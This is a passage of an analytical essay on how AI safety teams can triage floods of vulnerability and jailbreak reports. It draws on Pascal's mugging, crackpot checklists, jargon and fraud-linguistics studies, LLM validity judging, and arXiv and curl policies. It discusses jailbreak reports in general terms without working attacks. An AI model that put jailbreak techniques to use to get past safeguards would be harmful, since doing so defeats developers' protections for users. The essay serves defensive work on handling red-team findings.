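At those rates, 2,400 reports a month describe nothing that needs fixing, and establishing this takes at least 2,400 hours, the full-time work of about 15 engineers. Before the tenfold increase, Microsoft would have received about 1,000 reports a month. Even if 42% of those had described nothing to fix, checking them would have taken 420 hours at the same pace. The quality of the reports improved a good deal, but the time spent checking such reports still grew almost sixfold. The estimate excludes time spent on the 7,600 reports a month that did describe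 something to fix.

These figures are second-hand, and they are hard to reconcile with what Microsoft (2026) said in April, that it processes "thousands" of vulnerability reports each year. Ten thousand a month would be 120,000 a year. Most of the growth may have come after April, or the talk's figure may include submissions that Microsoft's statement left out. The time spent on each empty report matters more to the argument than the exact total, and Ellis also puts it at an hour, from his own experience.

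Smaller organisations are in a similar position. Open Source Security's *Rules of security* (2026) says that people who receive vulnerability reports "can't keep track of half of the incoming", though this is a complaint rather than a measurement. When curl refused all reports in July 2026, Valsorda first argued that the maintainers had gone too far. Within days he changed his mind and wrote that he could no longer argue that handling reports was the best use of time to protect users.

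### Which test to run first

A team can save time by splitting the check into several tests and stopping as soon as a report fails one. How much time this saves depends heavily on the order of the tests.

Suppose two independent tests, A and B, take *a* and *b* hours and reject a report with probabilities *r* and *q*. If the team runs A first, it runs B only when the report passes A, so the expected time is *a + (1 − r) × b* hours. If it runs B first, the expected time is *b + (1 − q) × a* hours. A should therefore go first when *a / r* is smaller than *b / q*. With any number of independent tests, the team should divide each test's time by its probability of rejecting a report and start with the lowest result.

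The table applies the rule to three tests for jailbreak reports that come with a prompt and a transcript. The figures are invented.

| Test | Minutes | Share rejected | Minutes ÷ share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search past reports for the same technique | 5 | 30% | 17 |
| Run the prompt several times | 20 | 60% | 33 |
| Have a specialist judge the quoted answer | 90 | 50% | 180 |

In this order, the average report takes 44 minutes to check, compared with 101 minutes in the reverse order. The same 14% of reports survive either way. A test that takes one minute but rejects only 1% of reports has a ratio of 100 minutes per rejection, so even though it is quick, it should come after the team has run the prompt.

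The rule relies on the tests being independent. If the reports that fail when the team runs the prompt are mostly ones a specialist would also have rejected, the specialist will reject far fewer than 50% of the remaining reports. The team should therefore measure each test's rejection rate among the reports that reach it.

A test can also reject real reports, whatever order the tests are run in. If each of three tests lets through 90% of real reports, only 73% get through all three. Suppose a team adds a quick filter before its two-hour check, and the filter wrongly rejects one real report in twenty. With *p* at 5%, *s* at 0.8 and *L* at 400 hours, those mistakes lose an average of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 400 hours, or 48 minutes, per report received. The filter is worth having only if it saves more time than that. If *L* is 40 hours, the filter has to save only about five minutes per report,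 so a filter that makes sense for minor flaws may be a poor choice for reports about weapons.

*Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, from Bugcrowd, which sells triage as a service, argues that a report should include a reproducible proof of concept or be verifiable by machine before a person spends time on it. Bugcrowd also limits how many reports new researchers can submit. Ellis considers these limits a temporary measure at best, because a vulnerability is a risk that needs reporting whoever finds it. His objection has less force against the proof-of-concept rule, which a reporter with a real finding can usually meet, than against the limits, which can delay a good report merely because of who sent it.

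### Claims with enormous stakes

A reporter can try to get past any threshold by claiming higher stakes. If the sender of the invented message had warned that the flaw would end civilisation, the team might put *L* at ten billion hours. The two-hour check would then be worthwhile even if the claim had only a one in four billion chance of being true, and hardly anyone could claim to be that sure the reporter was wrong.

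Philosophers know this problem as Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if refused. The number takes only a few symbols to write in a special notation, but writing it in ordinary digits would take far more material than the universe contains. The paper considers formal rules that assign higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Under such a rule, the stranger can increase the number of threatened deaths much faster than the probability of the threat shrinks, so anyone who multiplies the two will pay.

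*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue with more manageable numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and puts the odds that the mugger has magical powers and will use them to keep a promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet because he is committed to maximising expected utility.

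Before the mugger claims magic powers, Pascal rightly lowers his probability as the promised repayment grows. He gives the mugger a one-in-1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times, because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. Later, he mistakenly settles on a probability before he hears the size of the promise and then leaves it unchanged.

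In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson made a related suggestion, that a stranger's claim to control the fate of a great many people is only weakly correlated with what will happen to them. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) develops this into a "leverage penalty". Very few people can ever decide the fate of *N* others, so the starting probability that a given stranger's offer puts someone in that position should be roughly proportional to 1/*N*. Multiplying that probability by *N* lives cancels the *N*, so a mugger can't make the offer more attractive by threatening more people, only by providing better evidence.

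Laplace's argument about the witness who names the highest number has a similar effect, but only if the witness has a motive to exaggerate. Hanson's penalty applies even to a sincere reporter, because it depends on how rare it is to hold so much influence.

Yudkowsky himself raises a serious objection to the penalty. If the starting probability is small enough, no evidence a human could take in would make the claim believable. In his example, the mugger tears open the sky to prove his powers, and the listener still has to insist that the mugger is lying about the number of lives. A physicist would likewise have to reject a well-confirmed theory if it implied that people alive today could affect enough future lives.

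Yudkowsky offers a partial answer. Someone who sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of a billion should multiply their tiny starting probability by a billion. They may then pay the mugger five dollars while still believing that he is almost certainly lying. Their response is proportional to the evidence and does not depend on the number of lives at stake. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning "a bit suspicious". He would rather treat such evidence as a sign that his starting probability was wrong, and he considers the general problem unsolved.

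His other objection is closer to a safety team's work. The first nuclear physicists had to calculate whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not dismiss the idea as unlikely just because it would kill so many people, since the laws of physics don't depend on how much harm an event would do. Similarly, the number of people put at risk by a flaw in a widely used AI model depends on what the model can do and who uses it, so a reporter with no special powers could find a flaw that affects very many people.

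High stakes alone do not make a report a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky, who coined the term, complains that people came to use it for any high-stakes proposal, including ones with a reasonable chance of being right. The threshold formula applies as usual to a report with a 2% chance of describing a route to a biological weapon. Assigning lower probabilities to larger claims won't settle every remaining case. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends confident disbelief in the mugger, but concedes that some long-shot gambles can still look worthwhile under such a penalty.

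A triage team can decide on one test at a time, so it does not need to solve the philosophical problem. In the formula, *c* then stands for the effort the next step takes. For the invented report, that step is a short reply asking for the prompt and the name of a model, which takes perhaps five minutes.

Suppose there is a 2.4% chance that the reporter has broken at least one model, the figure for a report without a transcript when the base rate is 5%. Suppose also that, when asked for something testable, half of the reporters with a real finding would send it, and a tenth of the others would. About 11% of requests would then lead to a two-hour check, so each request would take an average of 18 minutes, including its share of the checks. With *s* at 0.8 and *L* at 400 hours, each request would avoid nearly four hours of expected loss, so it is worth sending even without counting any risk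 to civilisation. The call that the reporter demands with the head of safety would take longer and give the team nothing to test.

The result of each test determines whether the team should run another. If a report starts with a 5% chance of being real and fails a check that detects 80% of real vulnerabilities, its probability drops to about 1%. That is still above the threshold of 0.625%, so a second, independent check is justified. If the second check fails too, the probability drops to about 0.2% and the team should stop. If the team had accepted the reporter's figure of ten billion hours, it would have needed twelve failed checks before stopping, and the reporter could have raised that number by claiming a larger loss. A frightening claim can reasonably get its first quick test sooner than other reports do, but the team should run later tests only if the earlier results and its own estimate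 of the loss justify them.

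## What jargon and writing style reveal about a claim

A triager sees how a report is written before running any test. The invented report has words in capital letters, unfamiliar terminology and a deadline, which many people associate with cranks. The likelihood ratio of each feature determines how far it should change the team's estimate. However, hardly anyone has counted such features in both real and unfounded reports, and most advice about style comes from people who remember the ridiculous messages best.

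### Crackpot checklists

Scientists who receive grand claims from strangers have written lists of warning signs. *The Crackpot Index*, a 1998 scoring system by the mathematical physicist John Baez, starts each proposed revolutionary theory in physics at −5 points. It adds 3 points for each logically inconsistent statement, 5 for each word in capitals, 10 for each new term the writer doesn't define, and 40 for comparing oneself to Galileo. The heaviest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming a revolutionary theory without giving concrete testable predictions.

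The invented report scores about 90 under this system. "URGENT" adds 5 points, "recursive semantic resonance" and "ethical layer" add 10 each, praising a discovery without explaining it adds 20, and offering nothing testable adds 50. An editor could remove the capitals and odd terms without knowing whether the claim is true, and the report would still score 65. To remove the points for unexplained praise and the lack of anything testable, the reporter would have to supply a method and something to test.

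The philosopher Greg Restall (2003), in *A Crackpot Index*, was pleased that Baez assigns fewer points to an outright inconsistency than to a single word in capitals. A contradiction would refute a theory in physics, but it matters less in a vulnerability report because a reporter can explain an attack incoherently and still attach a prompt that works.

Adding points is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios if the points are proportional to the ratios' logarithms and the features are independent. If 5 points meant that a feature was 1.5 times as common among crackpots, 50 points would mean about 58 times. But Baez did not derive his weights from data, and his features overlap. Someone who compares himself to Galileo will often allege a conspiracy too, so giving 40 points for each counts much of the same evidence twice. In *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, a version for claims about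 prime numbers that he calls partly a joke, Caldwell also gives credit for signs of reasonableness, such as refereed publications in a related area.

In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, published in January 2008, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how someone could decide in ten minutes whether a long solution to a famous problem was worth reading. His first sign, which concerns only presentation, is that the authors don't use TeX, the typesetting program that most mathematicians use. He estimates that this sign catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, but he names two researchers who did important work without TeX, and a commenter added a third.

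The 60% is only one of the two rates needed for a likelihood ratio. If 5% of correct breakthroughs also arrived without TeX, the ratio would be about 0.08, and the absence of TeX would be strong evidence against a paper. If 20% did, the ratio would be 0.33. We can't tell from three names which share is closer to the truth.

Aaronson's better signs concern content: the argument would also prove something known to be false, such as that an easy problem is hard, or the result conflicts with a known impossibility theorem. He proved one such theorem himself and could later reject papers that violated it without reading them. A triager can do something similar with a report that a prompt typed into one chat has permanently removed the safeguards for every user, because typing a prompt does not retrain the model that other people use.

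The remaining signs depend more on who applies them. Aaronson calls his tenth, that the techniques seem "too wimpy" for the problem, the slipperiest sign but also the decisive one in many cases. One commenter thought that a celebrated, correct paper on testing whether numbers are prime would show three of the ten signs, including this one. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in the paper.

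Both lists are also somewhat less useful outside physics and mathematics. Simple public tricks have produced universal jailbreaks, so a weak-looking technique is poor evidence that a jailbreak doesn't work. Baez's list adds 10 points for sending a theory to a stranger and asking for secrecy, but a responsible security researcher also asks for secrecy until the company has a fix.

### How jargon affects readers

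The checklists count jargon against a writer. In experiments, it often makes readers think better of a text.

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. The good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while the bad ones only restated it. Some versions of each included irrelevant neuroscience, such as a remark that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe. The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students but not to experts, and it made the good explanations less satisfying to experts.

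One objection is that the neuroscience made the explanations longer, and readers may simply prefer longer explanations. Weisberg and two colleagues tested this with 322 people in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015). Length and neuroscience each independently raised readers' satisfaction.

Replications have given a less clear picture. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered online study with 430 people, short of the 1,000 they had planned, and found that irrelevant neuroscience mostly raised ratings among less expert readers. They also report ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students, collected in lectures between 2008 and 2022, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation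 from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. The lectures used only one of the original 18 items, so the result may not apply to the others. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which they cite, found a mild effect among laypeople.

Equations can have a similar effect. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees to each give two abstracts from published papers a rating out of 100. One of the two, chosen at random, had an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper, which made no sense there. The equation raised the average rating by 4.7 points. People with degrees in the humanities and social sciences rated the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher, while those from mathematics, science and technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

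Eriksson did not include a control with a meaningless extra sentence that had no mathematics. Readers may have rated the abstract higher because it was longer, or because the researchers had supposedly developed a "mathematical model." He also notes that the groups may differ in more than mathematical training. Individual differences were large, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so the equation was far from a reliable way to impress any given reader.

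"Recursive semantic resonance" has more in common with the sentences that Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues tested in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015). They used websites that string buzzwords together at random into grammatical sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", and asked 279 students to rate how profound each sentence was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.6, and 27% of the students gave an average above 3 ("fairly profound"). In a later study with 114 people, a mix of random sentences and vague real tweets averaged 2.72, compared with 3.05 for genuine motivational quotations and 1.44 for plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention".

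The instructions may have inflated these ratings. The researchers said that they were interested in how people experience the profound and asked participants to think about what each statement might mean. Four of the five answer choices described the statement as profound to some degree. Calling a sentence "somewhat profound" in a survey also takes much less effort than spending two hours on it. Still, people who did better on reasoning tests gave lower ratings to the nonsense but not to the real quotations, which suggests that they noticed the lack of meaning.

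These experiments measure how jargon changes readers' opinions, not how often it accompanies false claims, so none of them gives a likelihood ratio for jargon. They are more useful for deciding who should read the reports. An employee without the relevant expertise is more likely than an expert in the subject to give a jargon-filled report too much credit. Expertise in a neighbouring subject may not help, so a report that mixes prompting with biochemistry could impress a prompting specialist merely because of its biochemistry jargon.

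### Whether fraudulent papers read differently

Researchers have measured how writing style differs between genuine papers and one kind of bad work, papers based on fraudulent data. *Linguistic Traces of a Scientific Fraud* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2014) compared 24 fraudulent papers by the social psychologist Diederik Stapel with 25 of his genuine ones. Investigators had already determined which papers were fraudulent. Words expressing certainty made up 0.49% of the text in the fraudulent papers and 0.34% in the genuine ones, and the fraudulent papers also used more amplifiers such as "extremely". A statistical model classified 71.4% of the papers correctly, but it flagged 28% of the genuine papers as fraudulent, even though all the papers were by one author on similar topics. Markowitz and Hancock advised against using the model to detect fraud.

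The signal was much weaker across many different authors. *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science* (Markowitz and Hancock, 2016) matched 253 papers retracted for data fraud with 253 unretracted papers from the same journals. Its obfuscation index combined jargon, abstract wording, causal terms, poor readability and a lack of positive emotion words. The fraudulent papers scored higher on average, but a model using these features classified only 57.2% of papers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It flagged 60.5% of the fraudulent papers and 46% of the unretracted ones.

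This model is therefore about 0.76 times as likely to flag a sound paper as an unsound one. If the same likelihood ratio held for vulnerability reports, obscure writing would lower a 15% chance that a reported vulnerability is real to about 12%.

The difference in jargon would be hard for a reader to see. In Quartz's *Scientists commit fraud more often than you think*, Markowitz said that the fraudulent papers had about 60 more jargon-like words each. They averaged about 4,100 words, so that is roughly one extra jargon-like word in every 68. He and Hancock also counted any word missing from a dictionary of common English as jargon, which would include many terms that a careful specialist needs.

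The authors' first language is a possible confounder. First authors at Asian institutions wrote 31% of the fraudulent papers but 17% of the others. Markowitz and Hancock found that the gap in obfuscation didn't differ significantly between continents, but this doesn't show how much of the overall gap would remain after adjusting for continent. An institution's location is also only a rough guide to its authors' first language.

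In an undergraduate thesis, Zubaly compared 88 matched papers and found no significant difference in obfuscation, although a sample that small could easily miss an effect of this size. Zubaly also found no difference in language suggesting certainty.

Jargon is common in honest science too, and becoming more so. *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time* (Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues, 2017) analysed 709,577 abstracts published between 1881 and 2015 and found that readability fell steadily while the use of general scientific jargon grew. As more honest authors write this way, obscure writing becomes weaker evidence of dishonesty.

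### What hoaxes show about judging text alone

In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article about quantum gravity that its author, the physicist Alan Sokal, had deliberately filled with nonsense. Eriksson cites the hoax as evidence that experienced readers may not object to a text that makes no sense. But this was one submission to one journal, which did not use outside peer reviewers at the time. The editors may have relied more on Sokal's credentials as a physicist than on his prose.

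The journalist John Bohannon described a much larger test in *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013). He sent versions of a fake paper about a cancer drug to 304 open-access journals that charged authors fees. The paper claimed that the drug's effect depended on the dose, but its own graph showed the same effect at every dose. By the time he published, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Only 36 submissions drew comments that recognised any of the paper's scientific problems.

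Critics pointed out that Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so he could not show that open-access journals were worse. He did not submit a sound version of the paper either. The journals that reached a decision accepted 62% of the fakes. If they accepted sound papers at the same rate, acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence that a paper was sound. If they accepted 95% of sound papers, the ratio was about 1.5.

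In 2017 and 2018, James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 bogus papers for journals in gender studies and related fields, which they called "grievance studies". Journals had accepted seven by the time the hoax became public. The three did not send comparable papers to journals in other fields, so their results cannot show that these fields are more gullible than others. Some of the papers reported invented data. A reviewer who assumes the data are real can judge only whether the conclusions follow from them, so a well-made fabrication will pass review on that point.

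The hoaxes that relied on invented data are the closest to a modern vulnerability report, because a transcript can be fluent, consistent and made up, and closer reading won't reveal the fabrication. But reviewers could have found the error in Bohannon's graph from the paper alone. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew comments that identified any of the paper's problems, so it is worth telling triagers to compare a report's claims with its own evidence.

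### How language models changed the cue

Clear writing used to make a report more credible because describing a flaw precisely took effort and some understanding of the software, so people who could do it had often investigated carefully. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* that triagers treated clarity and structure as useful signs, and that language models have made these signs less reliable. Anyone can now produce a report with a summary, an impact statement and numbered steps, even if there is no flaw.

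No one has published the likelihood ratio before and after, but invented figures show how it can fall. Suppose that 80% of real reports and 30% of unfounded ones were once well organised. Good organisation then had a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and would have raised a report's chance of being real from 15% to 32%. If the shares are now 90% and 85%, the ratio is 1.06, and good organisation raises the same 15% chance only to about 16%. It has lost most of its value as evidence in this example because far more unfounded reports are now well organised.

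Looking for signs of AI use instead would barely help a team separate real reports from unfounded ones when nearly every reporter uses the same tools. Ding and colleagues argue that detectors and watermarks address where a text came from, not whether it is correct. curl's record supports this, since both the slop of 2025 and the much better reports of spring 2026 involved AI.

Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for triagers from the Chrome browser's security team, lists both kinds of cue. The stylistic cues include heavy use of emojis, long-winded theory and explanations of steps that any human researcher would take for granted. Triagers can check others, such as functions that do not exist or a stack trace (the list of function calls under way when a program crashed) that could not have occurred. The last column of the table extends these checks to jailbreaks.

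| Tell in a browser report | Quick check | Possible equivalent in a jailbreak report |
|---|---|---|
| A function that does not exist | Search the source code | A model or setting that does not exist |
| An irrelevant reference to a known vulnerability | Look up the reference | A cited paper that describes a different technique |
| An impossible stack trace | Compare it with the code | A transcript the product could not have displayed |
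| A claimed crash with no trace | Look for the trace | A claimed forbidden answer with no transcript |
| A flaw in a much older version | Check the version | A technique tested only on a retired model |

These checks are better than stylistic ones because a reporter can't pass them by asking for a rewrite, but they don't settle a case. An honest reporter may fail them by misremembering a model's name, and a language model may garble one function name while describing a real flaw. A report can also pass them and be wrong. Ding and colleagues point out that developers often fix vulnerabilities without announcing them, so a model that has read the code changes could present an old, fixed flaw as a new discovery. Every function in such a report would exist, and no public record would contradict it.

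Under Chromium's guide, triagers mostly do not judge a report by its prose. The guide tells them to skip to the code sections, check the references, look over the proof of concept without running it, and see whether any stack trace is plausible. They should analyse an AI-written report in detail only if it has a simple proof of concept that looks as if it could work or a trace that looks valid. The guide also says that using AI does not by itself make a report invalid.

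Under Chromium's guidance, triagers can generally put AI-written reports behind those that "look human-written and high-quality". This is hard to defend, because a reporter could move up the queue by deleting emojis and other signs of AI writing, while someone who openly used AI to describe a real flaw would wait. A team could avoid this by ranking reports on whether they contain a plausible proof of concept, which Chromium already asks triagers to look for.

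Another content cue is an assumption that the attacker has already broken in, which the open-source maintainer defnull describes as common in *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*. One report warned that an attacker who had obtained a secret signing key could forge signed cookies and run malicious code, but the serious problem there is the stolen key. Similarly, a reporter might paste dangerous instructions into a chat, ask the model to tidy them up and present the result as something the model revealed. A triager can spot this by asking what the attacker had at the start. Such a report may still matter if the model corrected or improved the instructions.

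### Whether a language model can spot invalid reports

Language models can also misjudge a report's prose. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports, of which companies had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. They gave GPT-5 the text of reports and told it to act as an expert reviewer and judge whether each was valid. On a test set of 1,989 reports, GPT-5 accepted 91.2% of the valid reports but recognised only 27.5% of the invalid ones.

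Its overall accuracy was 82%, which is worse than accepting every report would have been, since about 86% of them were valid. The companies and reporters had chosen to disclose these reports, which helps explain why the share of valid reports was so far above curl's.

The likelihood ratios are more useful because they don't depend on the mix of valid and invalid reports in the test. A "valid" verdict from GPT-5 has a ratio of 1.26, which would raise a report's chance of being real from 5% to 6.2%. An "invalid" verdict has a ratio of 0.32, which would lower that chance from 5% to 1.7%. In the earlier example, the serious claim was worth checking if its chance of being real was above 0.625%, so neither verdict would change the decision to check it.

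Some of GPT-5's mistakes came mostly from missing context rather than from being fooled by good writing. It had no information about which products each company had placed out of scope, so it accepted a report of a real issue on a website that the programme did not cover. It also couldn't see screenshots or videos. The "correct" answers were the reviewers' own decisions, which may depend partly on the reporter's reputation.

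Zheng and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on 7,953 of the reports. It did better than GPT-5, so the text contains some information about validity. However, RoBERTa may have learned as much about which topics companies tend to reject as about style, and patterns from past reports may not hold as reporters change their tools.

GPT-5 improved most when it could compare a report with past decisions. For reports about leaked information, the researchers retrieved up to three similar earlier reports, with the reasons for any rejection. GPT-5 then recognised 85.6% of the invalid reports, up from 29.3%, and accepted slightly more of the valid ones. Giving it the company's list of covered products instead made it less accurate overall. The test covered only one type of vulnerability. Retrieval also helps most when somebody has already reported something similar,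 and a new kind of jailbreak has no close precedent.

The table shows the measured results on the same scale. The first two rows come from research on scientific fraud, so the values in their last column apply only if the ratio is the same for vulnerability reports.

| What raised the flag | Bad work flagged | Sound work flagged | Likelihood ratio | A 15% chance falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation, many authors | 60.5% | 46% | 0.76 | 12% |
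| Stapel's wording | 71% | 28% | 0.40 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5, report text only | 27.5% | 8.8% | 0.32 | 5.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past reports | 42.5% | 4.4% | 0.10 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 with similar past decisions | 85.6% | 10.9% | 0.13 | 2.2% |

Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so its score is a poor guide to what a triage model can do now. A newer model still cannot determine from the text alone whether a transcript is genuine, but it may be able to check by running the prompt.

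### True findings in bad prose

In the same test, GPT-5 also rejected a real finding that the company had accepted, because the reporter had written so little. The report was about a proof-of-concept video that exposed someone's email address, and most of the evidence was in the video, which GPT-5 could not watch. GPT-5 changed its verdict when given a fuller account of the same problem from an earlier report.

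Triagers who rely on style are especially likely to misjudge people writing in a second language. These researchers may look careless if they send their own clumsy prose, or like a source of slop if they have a model rewrite it. Either way, they are marked down for something unrelated to whether the attack works. Bohannon used the association between awkward English and weak work in his hoax. He ran his fake paper through machine translation into French and back so that it would read like the work of a non-native speaker. The awkward English was unrelated to the paper's scientific flaws.

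Jailbreak reports add a complication because a misspelling or strange phrase in the prompt may be what makes the technique work. If a reporter asks a model to clean up the whole message, it may correct the prompt too, and the team will then test a version that never worked. Triagers should ask for the exact text the reporter sent to the target model, errors included, and should not tidy it themselves.

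A team can reduce the influence of style by having someone other than the specialist copy each report into a standard form, with fields for the model, the date, the exact prompt, the number of attempts and the unedited output. The specialist then judges the form and reads the original message only if something is unclear. The person copying could fill every field from a brief report in broken English but none from the invented report, however well a language model had rewritten it.

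## Rejecting reports before a full review

A triager can reject some reports within a minute or two, before a specialist sees them. Editors of scientific journals make the same kind of decision every day. Researchers can study the editors' mistakes because many rejected papers eventually appear in other journals.

### How journals reject papers at the desk

When a manuscript reaches a large journal, staff check that it is complete and pass it to an editor, who may be a full-time employee or a working scientist. The editor reads the abstract and cover letter, looks over the main results, and sometimes asks a colleague for an opinion. If the editor decides against outside review, which takes weeks or months, the author receives a short rejection letter, usually within days or a couple of weeks.

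An editor may desk reject a paper because it doesn't suit the journal, its result seems too minor, it lacks something the journal requires, or its summary already shows a serious flaw. Only the last reason means the paper is wrong. Selective journals also reject sound papers because they have room for only a few.

At such journals, desk rejection is the most common outcome. The medical journal *The BMJ* has said it rejects about two thirds of submissions without external review, and *PNAS* has said it rejects more than half this way.

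Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted only 62, but 808 were eventually published there or elsewhere. The researchers compared how often those 808 papers were cited.

On average, the editors chose well. Among the rejected papers, those rejected without review later received fewer citations than those rejected after review. Papers that reviewers scored lower also received fewer citations, whether or not the journal accepted them.

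The editors' judgment worked on the average paper but gave the most cited papers no visible advantage. The three journals rejected all 14 of the most cited papers in the study, 12 of them at the desk. That is close to the ten or eleven desk rejections expected by chance, since the journals desk rejected roughly three quarters of all manuscripts.

Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Authors may have improved their papers after the rejection, and a paper's citations depend partly on where it appears. Fourteen papers are also too few to show whether editors are biased against unusual work or cannot recognise it. Still, a safety team should worry about the same pattern, because a few reports account for most of the harm it can prevent. A quick filter could look accurate across all reports and still be useless on the ones about weapons.

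In *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982), Peters and Ceci tested whether journals would recognise good work they had already published. They took 12 articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented, unknown ones, and sent each article back to the journal that had printed it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed, which left nine articles to go through review. The journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

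Peters and Ceci's result is better evidence that two reviews of the same paper often disagree than that reviewers are prejudiced against unknown authors, although many people read it as evidence of prejudice. They did not resubmit any articles under prestigious names for comparison. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions, or about seven in nine. Eight rejections out of nine is therefore close to what one would expect if reviewers had treated the published articles like any other submission, whether or not they were prejudiced.

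### Where the comparison with journals fails

If a journal wrongly rejects a paper, the author can send it to another journal. If four journals each have a 70% chance of rejecting a good paper and decide independently, the chance that all four reject it is 24%. A person who reports a vulnerability often has only one place to send it, because only the company that runs the model can change its safeguards. At the same rejection rate, the chance that a good report is rejected stays at 70%. Sending the report again may not help much if the same team applies the same rule.

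A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is a partial exception. The reporter can write to each company, and a second may confirm what the first dismissed. But the second company can only protect its own model, so users of the first company's model remain at risk unless that company reopens the report.

Journals also have to reject sound papers because space and readers' time are limited. A safety team can accept every real report it receives, but it lacks the time to find out which ones are real. Triage therefore has no direct equivalent to rejecting a paper as true but dull, except when a reporter has bypassed a safeguard and obtained nothing that matters.

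### How arXiv tightened its rules

arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, is in some ways closer to a safety team's inbox. Its volunteer moderators quickly decide whether a paper belongs on the site, not whether it is correct, and machine-written submissions have made that decision harder. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, that the site received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 two years earlier. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or one for every four or five papers.

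The site has added three kinds of restriction since autumn 2025. The first requires computer scientists who want to post a review article or position paper to show that a journal or conference has already accepted it after peer review, The Decoder reported. This saves moderators time but defeats much of the purpose of a site for papers that nobody has reviewed yet. An AI developer that considered reports only from researchers with an outside expert's endorsement would face a similar problem, and would also encourage researchers to show a dangerous technique to more people.

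In May 2026 the site announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked output from a language model. According to CERN Courier (2026), moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. This is a sensible standard because moderators only have to find something that no author who had read the paper would have left in, rather than guess whether a machine wrote the prose. But the rule catches only careless people, and someone has to look for the evidence. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that the site could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

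Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two submissions a month and three active at a time. Rejected papers count towards the total, so one mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out how many papers an author using AI can reasonably produce.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of science entering the record to volunteers' available time rather than to how much science people are doing, though she accepts that the moderators are under great pressure. She is right about the limit, but without it the number of volunteers would still determine how many papers get a proper look, as in any full queue. The limit mainly affects whose papers wait, delaying those of prolific authors and sparing people who post once or twice a year.

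Submissions rose 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, the first month under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data isn't enough to tell whether they would have risen faster without the limit. But a limit per person only removes the papers that people would have submitted above it, and doesn't curb growth in the number of people submitting. A safety team would gain very little from such a rule if its unfounded reports came from thousands of strangers who each wrote once.

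### What curl tried

The curl project has tried more ways of discouraging bad reports than most projects. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk in which Stenberg described the results.

Stenberg required reporters to declare on the submission form whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Such a requirement penalises those who answer honestly, and the project could not check the answers. He then banned people who sent AI-written reports, but they could open new accounts the next day. He also shamed them in public, which had some effect but did not stop the reports.

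Finally, curl stopped paying for reports. It had offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg blames these rates for reporters labelling everything critical. On 4 February, a few days after the bounty ended, he wrote that early data suggested ending it "may not make much difference". That was too soon to judge, and when curl's reports did improve that spring, better AI tools were probably the main reason. But an audience member at his talk said their project, which had never paid for reports, had seen a 600% increase in bad ones. Money cannot have caused that increase directly, although some senders may have been practising for programmes that do pay.

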